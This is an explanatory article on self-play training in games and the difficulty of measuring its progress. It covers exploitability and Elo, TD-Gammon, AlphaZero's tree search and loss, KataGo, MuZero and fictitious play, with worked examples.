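# Self-play training in games and the problem of measuring its progress

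## Games, self-play and what it means to play well

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against copies or earlier versions of itself. Arthur Samuel used a form of it for checkers in the 1950s. It first reached the level of human masters in backgammon, in the early 1990s, and has since produced the strongest known players of Go, chess, poker and Stratego. The best-known program trained this way is DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Self-play also makes strength hard to measure, because a program that practises only against itself has no outside standard for comparison.

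### Games, policies and rewards

A game consists of players, the moves open to each player in each situation, and a rule that gives every player a payoff when play ends. An agent is a program that plays the game, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose moves. In current programs, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the position and assigns a probability to each legal move.

Most such agents learn by reinforcement learning, without a database of correct moves. As Plaat (2020) explains in *Learning to Play*, the agent acts, its environment returns a new situation and a number called the reward, and over many such exchanges the agent learns which actions lead to more reward. In chess the reward is typically +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and it arrives only when the game ends, perhaps forty moves after the deciding mistake. Many agents therefore also learn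 to estimate a position's value, which is the average reward to expect from that point on if both sides follow some given policies. In chess, a position usually has a value close to +1 for a side that is a queen ahead.

Chess is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. Two-player poker is also zero-sum, because every chip one player wins comes from the other's stack. Bridge is zero-sum between the two partnerships, but partners win and lose together.

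Games also differ in what the players can see. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the distinction with Go, a game of perfect information in which both players see every stone, and Texas Hold'em, in which each player holds private cards. In backgammon, the dice make the future uncertain, but neither player knows anything that the other doesn't. In rock-paper-scissors, each player's choice is hidden only briefly, until both hands are open.

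### Rock-paper-scissors, worked through

Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the player who picks the row receives:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The player who picks the column receives the same number with its sign reversed.

A best response is the policy that scores highest against one given, fixed opponent. Against someone who always throws rock, it is to throw paper every time. More generally, suppose that the opponent throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. The three possible replies then earn, on average per throw:

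- paper: r − s
- rock: s − p
- scissors: p − r

A best response to an opponent's strategy is one with the highest expected payoff against it. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) analyses 43 bots from competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. One of the simplest throws 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors. The best response to it is rock, which earns an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per throw.

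The three averages always add up to zero. The largest of them therefore can't be negative, and it is zero only when all three are, which requires r = p = s = 1/3. So the even mixture is the only policy against which no reply earns anything on average. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium: a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium pays the same, and that payment is the value of the game, meaning the result under perfect play by both sides. For rock-paper-scissors it is 0. (Checkers also comes out level. Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 that perfect play ends in a draw.)

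Exploitability is how much a best response wins from a policy beyond the value of the game. Against "always rock", the best response wins 1 per throw, so the exploitability is 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible, or 1,000 points over a match of 1,000 throws. Against the even mixture, every reply earns 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 on average, so the exploitability is 0. A policy can vary its throws and still be fully exploitable. Another of the competition bots derives its throws from the digits of pi, and a best response would use the same digits to win every time. The even mixture is protected because even someone who knows the policy can't predict its next throw. However, it also wins nothing on average against any opponent, including "always rock".

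### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with a different number, the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. It turns a difference between two ratings into a predicted score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a player rated d points above the opponent,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

If one player's Elo rating is 200 points higher than another's, 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316 and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76 points in 100 games. Plaat puts a chess beginner at around 800, a mid-level player at 1600 and a professional at 2400. For the 800-point gap between successive levels, the formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%.

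Chess officials look these numbers up in tables, which the formula closely approximates, according to *Some comments on the Rating system* by FIDE, the international chess federation. FIDE (2023) describes the rating scale as arbitrary. Adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction, so a rating has meaning only relative to the other players in the pool. Elo also places all players on a single scale, which can produce wrong predictions when strategies beat each other in a cycle. If "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" play a tournament, they finish with equal ratings, so the formula predicts even matches, although every match between two of them is completely one-sided. Real games also contain some cycles of this kind.

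### Learning from one's own games

In self-play, the current network chooses the moves for both sides or plays against a checkpoint, a version of itself saved earlier in training. After each game or batch of games, a learning rule adjusts the network slightly based on the results, and the agent plays again. This loop may run for thousands or millions of games. An early success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM.

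TD-Gammon's network took in a position and estimated how likely each side was to win, either normally or by a "gammon", which counts double. To choose a move, the program scored every position it could reach with the dice it had rolled and went to the best one. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the rule by which it learned:

change in weights = α × (Y[t+1] − Y[t]) × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y[k], summed over k = 1 to t.

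Here Y[t] is the network's estimate at step t, and α is a small constant that scales the correction. ∇Y[k] is the direction in which the network's weights must move to raise its estimate for position k. If the estimate rises from one position to the next, the rule treats the earlier estimate as too low and raises it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. At 0 it applies only to the latest position, and at 1 it applies at full strength to every position back to the start of the game. The final correction uses the game's actual result in place of Y[t+1], while all earlier ones compare two of the network's own estimates.

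The network's weights started out random, and its first games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal game between people. Within a few thousand games it had learned elementary tactics such as hitting the opponent's exposed pieces. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the raw board position played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from recorded expert games. Adding Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input made the network much stronger. TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players in 1991, about a quarter of a point per game, and version 2.1 later lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. Forty games is a small sample in a game with dice, but top players were convinced enough to abandon a move that had been the near-universal choice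 for three common opening rolls for 30 years, after TD-Gammon's analysis favoured another.

Self-play is appealing partly because it needs no expert games, which carry the experts' mistakes along with their skill. (TD-Gammon at its best still relied on human knowledge through its hand-designed features.) It also gives the learner an opponent of its own strength. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tried a far cruder learner than TD-Gammon. They took a network with 3,980 weights, all set to zero, added random noise to make a mutant, let the two play a few games, and moved the original 5% of the way towards the mutant if the mutant won. In a follow-up experiment, they trained a variant of this learner against fixed opponents. Against a weak opponent it learned quickly at first and then more slowly, and against a strong one it learned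 very little until it began to win occasionally. The variant did better playing against its own current version than against any fixed opponent, because its chance of winning stayed near 50%, where it could learn the most from a game.

The crude learner eventually won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair concluded that TD-Gammon's success came more from self-play and backgammon itself than from the learning rule. They acknowledge that their program played far below the level of the later TD-Gammon, but Tesauro also thinks backgammon suits self-play. Dice rolls lead to a wide range of positions. Without them, two copies of a program can keep playing the same sort of game and may end up with "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results". Tesauro cites failures of this kind in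 checkers and Go. Pollack and Blair call such outcomes "mediocre stable states", in which two equally matched sides settle for draws, for example, or for one narrow style, and neither has a reason to change.

### Why the training score shows so little

An agent scores 50% on average against an exact copy of itself, however well or badly it plays. To see why, let u(A, B) be A's average payoff against B in a zero-sum game where both sides have the same options (in chess, the players can swap colours between games). Then u(A, B) = −u(B, A), so u(A, A) = −u(A, A), which means u(A, A) = 0. The score against a copy therefore doesn't measure how exploitable a policy is. In rock-paper-scissors, "always rock" draws every game against itself and an even mixture of the three moves breaks even against itself, although the first is as exploitable as a policy can be and the second is the least exploitable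 policy in the game.

A learner's matches against a slightly different version of itself give some information about its progress, but less than one would hope. In Pollack and Blair's first long run, the learner's win rate against PUBEVAL climbed from 0 to about 33% by generation 20,000 and then began to falter. Without PUBEVAL they would have missed this, because the mutants succeeded more and more often as training went on, which looks like accelerating progress. They suspected that their contests were so short that lucky mutants got through and the network drifted.

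A competitor's score changes whenever its opponents change, so scores from different stages of training can't be compared directly, as they could for a robot learning alone to avoid walls. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) examines this problem in simulated robots that evolve as predators and prey.

### Three meanings of "strong"

People mean at least three things by a "strong" player, so results against outside opponents don't by themselves show that a player is strong. The player may beat a given set of opponents, which a tournament table or an Elo rating reflects. It may be hard to exploit, even for an opponent that has studied only that player. Or it may do well with opponents or partners it never met in training.

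The rock-paper-scissors bots show that an agent's average return and its exploitability can differ widely. In the competitions, a match lasted 1,000 throws and each bot could see its history, so a clever bot could work out its opponent's habits. Lanctot and colleagues used the 43 bots as a population of opponents. They measured an agent's average return against the population and estimated its exploitability by the most that any single bot won from it.

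| Agent | Average return per match | Most that any bot wins from it |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |
| Even mixture | 0 | 9 |
| Greenberg, winner of the second competition | 288 | 4 |
| Q-learning, sees the last throw | −531 | 995 |
| Q-learning, sees the last 10 throws | −1 | 9 |

The true exploitability of the even mixture is 0. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the 9 comes from taking the maximum of noisy averages and from the bots' deterministic random-number generators. The column on the right can also be too low, since a weakness shows up only if one of the 43 bots exploits it. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning programs to beat each bot in turn, the programs won an average of 420 points per match, while the best opponent within the population averaged 316.

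Greenberg runs many predictors of its opponent's next throw at once and follows whichever strategy has been working best. It wins heavily and loses almost nothing. The even mixture is just as safe but would finish in the middle of the table in any tournament. The two Q-learning agents (Q-learning is a standard reinforcement-learning method) are the closest to self-play, since each trained against another learner of the same type. The one that remembered one throw was almost as bad as "always rock". The one that remembered ten was about as safe as the even mixture and equally unable to profit from a bot that always throws rock. Another learner, which trained against the bots instead, reached 220 points per match. When Lanctot and colleagues trained it on 33 bots and tested it on the other 10, over 50 different splits, it still won but averaged only 120 to 130.

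*Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (DiGiovanni and Zell, 2021) distinguishes three standards for playing well: doing well with copies of oneself, doing well against a target class of opponents, and safety, which means never averaging less than one could guarantee against any opponent. The first can mislead when the players' interests overlap. In Stag Hunt, two hunters who both go for the stag get the most, but a hunter who goes for it alone fails, so both going for rabbits is also a Nash equilibrium. One training run might produce agents that always hunt stag, and another might produce agents that always hunt rabbits. The stag hunters get the best result in the game when they play each other, but a stag hunter paired with an agent from the other run gets nothing.

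## Tree search guided by a learned network and a learned model

TD-Gammon scored the positions one move ahead and chose the move that led to the best one. Later programs look much further ahead with a tree search, and the best known of them, DeepMind's AlphaZero, also learns from that search. Its neural network suggests moves, the search tests them against the opponent's likely replies, and the network is then trained to suggest the moves that the search favored.

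Chess programs traditionally search by minimax, looking as far ahead as possible, trying every move and assuming that each side picks its best one. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which appeared in 2006, grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, returning more often to moves that seem promising and deliberately leaving some moves out. Plaat, who had learned to write programs that used minimax, recalls that this seemed strange but worked far better in Go. Even so, Go programs stayed at about the level of strong amateurs until AlphaGo combined MCTS with neural networks.

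### How one search works

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero one network with two outputs. For any position, it produces a probability for each legal move, which serves as that move's prior, and a value between −1 and +1, which estimates the result of the game for the player to move. In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move. A simulation is one trip down the tree and back up:

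1. Selection. Starting from the current position (the root), the search repeatedly takes the move with the highest PUCT score, until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
2. Expansion. It adds that position to the tree.
3. Evaluation. The network produces priors and a value for the new position. Older forms of MCTS played random moves to the end of the game at this point. If the game is already over, its real result replaces the network's value.
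4. Backup. The search carries the value back up the path. It adds one to the visit count of every move on the way and updates each move's average value, reversing the sign at every level because the game is zero-sum.

The PUCT score of a move a is

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that went through the move, P(a) is its prior and N(a) is its number of visits. The total counts visits to all the moves from that position. The second term is large for a move with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as the search keeps trying the move. After that, the move gets more visits only if its average value stays high. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. KataGo, a Go program described below, uses 1.1. DeepMind's later MuZero increases c with the number of visits, but only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 visits.

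After the last simulation, AlphaZero chooses its move by visit counts. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) gives the general rule:

probability of a = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ), summed over all moves b.

τ is the "temperature". At τ = 1, a move's probability is its share of the visits, and lower temperatures shift probability towards the most visited move. AlphaZero chooses moves in proportion to their visits during training, which keeps its games varied, and always picks the most visited move in matches.

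### Eight simulations by hand

Suppose a player has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let c be 1, and let an untried move have an average value of 0. The priors and returned values are invented, and the scores are calculated from the formula.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Value returned | Its new average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
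| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | B | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.22 | B | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.24 | B | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.26 | B | +0.4 | +0.4 |

At the start no move has any visits, so all the scores are 0 and the prior breaks the tie in favour of A. A still leads on the second simulation. Its position is already in the tree, so the search goes one move deeper and reaches a strong reply by the opponent. A's average drops to −0.2, and the search switches to B and stays there. A's score rises slowly while the search visits B, so a longer search would return to A.

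The search ends with 2 visits to A, 6 to B and none to C, which changes A's probability from the network's 60% to 25% and B's from 30% to 75%. C was never visited because its low prior kept it from ranking first. As long as B's average stays at 0.4, C can't overtake B until the search has run more than 16 simulations.

AlphaZero mixes random noise into the priors at the root during training to keep good moves from staying hidden in this way. KataGo does the same, using 75% of the network's prior and 25% noise. The noise comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of probabilities that add up to 1, and its setting depends on the typical number of legal moves in the game.

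### How the network learns from the search

AlphaZero stores each position with the visit shares from its search, written π, and adds the result of the game, z, once it ends. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

Here v is the network's value and p(a) its probability for move a. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the visit shares. The third penalises large weights. Its constant c is different from the c in the PUCT score.

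If the network's value in the example above was 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second is −(0.25 × log 0.6 + 0.75 × log 0.3), or about 1.03, and would fall to 0.56 if the network gave the moves 25%, 75% and 0%. Training therefore raises the value of this position and moves probability from A to B. The next search from this position will start with B and can use its simulations to test B more deeply.

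All the information in this loop comes from the program itself, apart from the rules of the game. A falling loss means that the network predicts its own searches and results better, but it doesn't show that the program plays better, because a weak player can be as predictable as a strong one.

### Why the search can teach the network

Anthony, Tian and Barber independently developed the same idea, which they called Expert Iteration, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). A fast "apprentice", the network, plays games to produce positions. A slow "expert", the tree search, analyses each position, and the apprentice trains to imitate the expert. The new apprentice then guides the expert's searches, which makes the expert stronger, and the cycle repeats. How fast the pair improves depends on how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice and how much of that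 difference the apprentice can make up by imitation.

They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their first expert was plain MCTS with 10,000 simulations per move and no network. An apprentice network trained on its moves played about as well without any search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When the apprentice guided the search, the guided version won 97% of its games against plain MCTS. The network made the search half as fast, but plain MCTS with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original version, so the network's guidance improved play far more than spending the extra time on plain search.

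The training target also affected playing strength. One apprentice was trained to predict only the expert's chosen move, and another to predict the expert's visit shares. They predicted the expert's moves about equally well, with errors of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are almost equally good, their visit shares are close, so confusing them adds little to the apprentice's training loss, and training can focus on positions where the choice matters.

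Anthony and colleagues compared Expert Iteration with REINFORCE, a standard learning rule that the first AlphaGo had used. REINFORCE makes moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. Expert Iteration learned faster and more steadily. They credit the search, which considers several possible replies to each move and so keeps the plans from overfitting to the current opponent. This is an advantage over self-play without search, because the search can consider replies that the opponent would never have played. However, the same network still judges the resulting positions.

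Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, describe mathematically what the search does to the network's probabilities. They show that the visit shares approximate the probabilities y that maximise

Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ × KL(P, y), with λ = c√N / (m + N).

N is the total number of visits, m is the number of legal moves, and KL(P, y), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y has moved from the priors P. It is 0 when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The search thus favors moves with high average values but is penalized for departing from the priors. The penalty's weight, λ, shrinks as the number of simulations grows. With three moves and c = 1, λ is about 0.26 after 8 simulations and 0.035 after 800.

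This also explains why the result should improve on the network. Keeping the priors unchanged would incur no penalty, so the best y must have an average value at least as high as theirs. In the worked example, the priors have an average value of 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0, and the visit shares have 0.25 × (−0.2) + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.25. But this improvement is measured only by the search's own values, which come from the network. Silver and colleagues point out that averaging over many positions lets the network's errors cancel, whereas minimax passes the largest error up to the root. Averaging can't remove an error that the network makes throughout a branch of the tree, and attackers have found errors that survive the search even in KataGo.

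The maximisation problem has an exact solution, y(a) = λP(a) / (α − Q(a)), where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the worked example it gives A 22%, B 73% and C 5%. The visit shares were 25%, 75% and 0%, so the exact solution gives C some probability even though the search never tried it. Grill and colleagues used the exact solution in place of visit shares in a scaled-down version of MuZero and compared the two on the video game Ms. Pac-Man. With 5 simulations per move, the exact solution learned faster and reached a much higher final score, mostly because it gave the network a better training target. From about 24 simulations per move, the two performed roughly equally.

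### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind trained a network for the first AlphaGo to predict human experts' moves in 30 million positions, then improved it through self-play using REINFORCE. During search, AlphaGo evaluated a new position by combining a value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game played to the end.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) dropped both the human games and the quick simulated games. It started from random play and trained on its own searches, as just described. Anthony and colleagues estimated that it used about 100,000 times as much computation as their Hex program. It kept two aids that suited Go. It used the board's symmetry to turn each position into eight training examples, and it let a new network generate games only after that network had scored 55% against the previous best.

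AlphaZero drops those aids too. Chess and shogi (Japanese chess) lack Go's symmetry, so it trains on each position as it stands. The latest network always plays the next games, without a promotion test. It also predicts the average result instead of the chance of winning, because chess games are often drawn. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the three games, using the same settings except for the amount of root noise. They used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs (chips built for neural networks) to generate games and 64 newer TPUs to train the networks.

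| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days of training |
| Wins, draws and losses in 100 games | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were traditional champion programs. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero's network must have directed the search to far more useful positions.

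The network is much weaker without search. DeepMind rated the finished AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. That rate is too low to check in a match, but the gap is clearly very large. A rating for a program like this therefore describes a network together with an amount of search, and two ratings are comparable only if both amounts of search are known. The gap also matters for training, because the network can learn from the search only while the search plays better than the network alone.

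### Cutting the cost: KataGo

AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 TPU-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of it, took the equivalent of about 74 years on a single V100, a high-end graphics processor (GPU). Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained KataGo past ELF's strength with about 27 V100s in 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years, which is roughly one-fiftieth of ELF's computation. KataGo also started from random play, without any human games.

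Wu started from a conflict between the training needs of the network's two outputs. The value output benefits from many quick games, because each game provides only one result to learn from. The move probabilities benefit from long searches, because a short search seldom departs from the prior and so provides little to learn from. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) makes the same point about training on a small budget, where short searches that mostly repeat the network's top-ranked move produce many positions but little new information about moves.

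KataGo mixes long and short searches during self-play. On a random quarter of its turns, it searches up to 600 positions, later 1,000, and records the search result for training. On the other turns, it searches only up to 100, later 200, and plays the move without recording the search. This makes games faster while ensuring that the training data still comes from thorough searches.

KataGo also guarantees a minimum number of visits, √(2 × P(a) × total visits), to moves promoted by the noise at the root. Otherwise the search may drop a good move that looks bad at first. Most of the promoted moves are bad, so KataGo subtracts the forced visits before training unless the search finds the move to be good. The network can then learn from the good moves found this way without learning to imitate the noise.

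KataGo's network also learns to predict three things that AlphaZero's does not: the opponent's next move, the final score and which player will own each point of the board. If the network loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership prediction will be wrong in that corner. Wu also let the network combine information from the whole board ("global pooling") and gave it some features specific to Go, such as whether a group of stones is open to a standard capturing sequence.

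To measure what each technique contributed, Wu trained a series of networks for about two days each, leaving out one technique at a time:

| Technique left out | Elo reached | Extra training time needed to match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1329 | – |
| Mixing long and short searches | 1242 | 37% |
| Forced visits and their removal | 1276 | 25% |
| Global pooling | 1153 | 60% |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1255 | 30% |
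| Predicting ownership and score | 1139 | 65% |
| Go-specific features | 1168 | 55% |

These factors multiply to a speed-up of about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspects that the short runs understate the gains, since several techniques were still becoming more useful when the runs stopped. He attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in engineering. Even with these gains, the later KataGo networks had taken over 15,000 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the first run, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

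Recent work has tried to make training more efficient by changing where games begin. AlphaZero starts every game from the opening position, which takes a lot of computation when games are long. Go-Exploit starts some games from positions saved from earlier games or searches. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) criticises Go-Exploit for treating all saved positions alike, when the network can learn much more from some than from others.

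### MuZero: searching without the rules

AlphaZero's search relies on a perfect simulator. The rules determine which position follows a move, which moves are legal in each position of the tree, and when a game is over. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three with a model that MuZero learns from its games. It consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

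- The representation function turns the recent positions, or video frames, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a move and produces the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

MuZero's search is nearly the same as AlphaZero's, but below the root it moves from one hidden state to another without using the real game. At the root, MuZero gets the legal moves from the real game. Deeper in the tree, it may consider illegal moves or continue after the game has ended. In practice, the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its games.

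To train the model, MuZero takes a position from a stored game and "unrolls" the model from there. It computes the hidden state for that position, then applies the dynamics function to the next five moves that were actually played. At every step it compares the model's predictions with the record. The predicted move probabilities should match the visit shares from the search at that point in the game, the predicted value should match the final result, and the predicted reward should match the reward received. The loss adds up these errors over all the steps, and training adjusts the three functions together:

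loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖², summed over k = 0 to 5.

In video games, where an episode can last half an hour, the value target is the sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of all rewards after that, with later rewards counting slightly less.

This loss doesn't require the hidden state to resemble the board, so the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect rewards, values or good moves. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gives the right values, whatever else it gets wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that whether a model meets this standard depends on the policies it has to evaluate. A simple model may be enough for a few policies, but fewer models qualify as the number of policies grows, until only the true model is left. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian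 Control* (2026) studies when this kind of learning provably works in a much simpler class of problems, where the task is to control a linear system with random noise.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, with a somewhat smaller network. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested it on 57 Atari video games. These have no opponent, so this isn't self-play in the usual sense, but the game score provides a fixed measure of progress, which self-play lacks. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, MuZero's median score was 2,041%, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. The median doesn't reflect MuZero's complete failure in some games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to explore at length before earning any points, MuZero scored 0 and the human tester 4,753.

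A variant called MuZero Reanalyze learns more from each game played by searching old positions again with the latest network. With 200 million frames of play per game, a hundredth of what the main version used, it reached a median of 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier result with that much data.

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the trained programs with longer searches. In Go, MuZero had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, yet in searches of up to 10 seconds its learned model worked about as well as AlphaZero's perfect simulator. In Atari, more search helped only a little and stopped helping at about 100 simulations, and the network played well with no search at all. They suggest that the model is less accurate for Atari than for Go.

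### Dice and very short searches

MuZero's dynamics function predicts one next state for each move, which doesn't work for backgammon, where the next position also depends on the dice. Stochastic MuZero first predicts an "afterstate", the situation after the player's move but before the roll, and then the possible outcomes of the roll with their probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, lists backgammon and the number puzzle 2048 among the games Stochastic MuZero can handle. The same overview describes Sampled MuZero, which considers only a sample of the possible moves. This makes search practical when there are too many moves to list, as when a robot can turn a joint by any angle.

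Gumbel MuZero addresses a problem with very short searches. In the worked example, the first two simulations both went to A. If the search had stopped there, the training target would have been 100% A, although the search had just found a strong reply to it. Gumbel MuZero instead draws a few different moves at random, favouring the likelier ones, and divides the simulations evenly among them. It then drops the worse half and repeats until one move is left. With two simulations, it would normally try two different moves once each. It also trains the network on the values the search found instead of on visit counts. Ivo Danihelka and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in 2021 and obtained strong play in Go with as few as two or four simulations per move.

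### What MuZero's model gets right and wrong

If two simulations are enough, the learned model's contribution is unclear. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on three single-player tasks without randomness: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. It then compared the rewards each agent's model predicted with the rewards the same actions actually produced.

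The models' predictions for the agent's own policy were very accurate one or two steps ahead and got steadily worse over longer stretches, even within the 5 or 10 steps the models had trained on. Predictions for other policies were worse. He et al. tested every possible sequence of four or eight actions from sampled positions, and the model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. They also used models from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later, better policies, and the errors were large in the pole and spacecraft tasks. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search can't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

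To test planning directly, they gave every action an equal prior, so that the learned priors would not steer the search, and evaluated new positions by random play inside the model instead of with the value network. This search worked with the true rules. With the learned model, it did much worse in the pole task and failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. Once they restored the learned priors, planning with the learned model did modestly better than the raw network in the pole and spacecraft tasks but never beat it in Breakout.

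In both AlphaZero and MuZero, the prior saves time by steering the search to promising moves, but in MuZero it also keeps the search among familiar moves, where the model is more reliable. He and colleagues speculate that the model helps mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies, and less by finding new plans. They also cite an earlier study by Jessica Hamrick and colleagues, in which planning helped MuZero mostly during training and added little at test time in most tasks.

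These results don't necessarily conflict with MuZero's success in long Go searches, since those searches used both the learned priors and the value network. He and colleagues didn't test any board games, and they note that models trained with additional losses might do better. One candidate is EfficientZero, a MuZero variant that also trains the predicted hidden state to match the one computed from the next real observation.

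In a two-player game, the model has to predict what follows the opponent's moves as well as the agent's own. During self-play, both sides play in nearly the same way. An outside opponent may play differently, and if the findings carry over to board games, its unusual moves would lead the search to positions where MuZero's model is least accurate. AlphaZero would still apply the rules correctly in those positions, although its network might misjudge who is winning.

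## Choosing the opponents to train against

AlphaZero always plays against its latest network, which has worked very well in chess and Go. But in a game where strategies beat each other in a cycle, an agent trained this way can keep learning forever without becoming harder to beat. The usual remedy is to save checkpoints during training and reuse some of them as opponents. The algorithms below differ mainly in which checkpoints they reuse and how often.

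### Going round in circles

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent throws only rock in round 1, and each later round of training replaces it with a best response to the previous version. In round 2 it throws paper, in round 3 scissors, and in round 4 rock again. From then on, each version wins every game against the version before it and loses every game to the one two rounds back. In round 301 the agent throws only rock, so it is as exploitable as it was in round 1.

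The agent also forgets. It could beat rock in round 2, but it loses to rock in round 3 because its only training opponent threw paper. A neural network changes more gradually, but it tends to forget for the same reason, since it gets no reward for keeping a skill it doesn't need against its current opponent.

### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed a way out in 1951. Fictitious play needs the game's full payoff table, and it runs as follows:

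1. Each player makes any first move.
2. Each player counts how often the opponent has made each move so far.
3. Each player makes the best response to those frequencies, and both go back to step 2.

The output is each player's overall mix of moves, not the latest move. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the exact course of the method in rock-paper-scissors. Both players throw rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on in ever longer runs. The last column below follows from Wang's counts:

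| Throws so far | Rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability of the overall mix |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 0.22 |
| 900 | 280, 300, 320 | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 29,800, 30,000, 30,200 | 0.0022 |

The players still cycle, and anyone who knows the method can predict the next throw. Only the average gets better, and each tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many throws.

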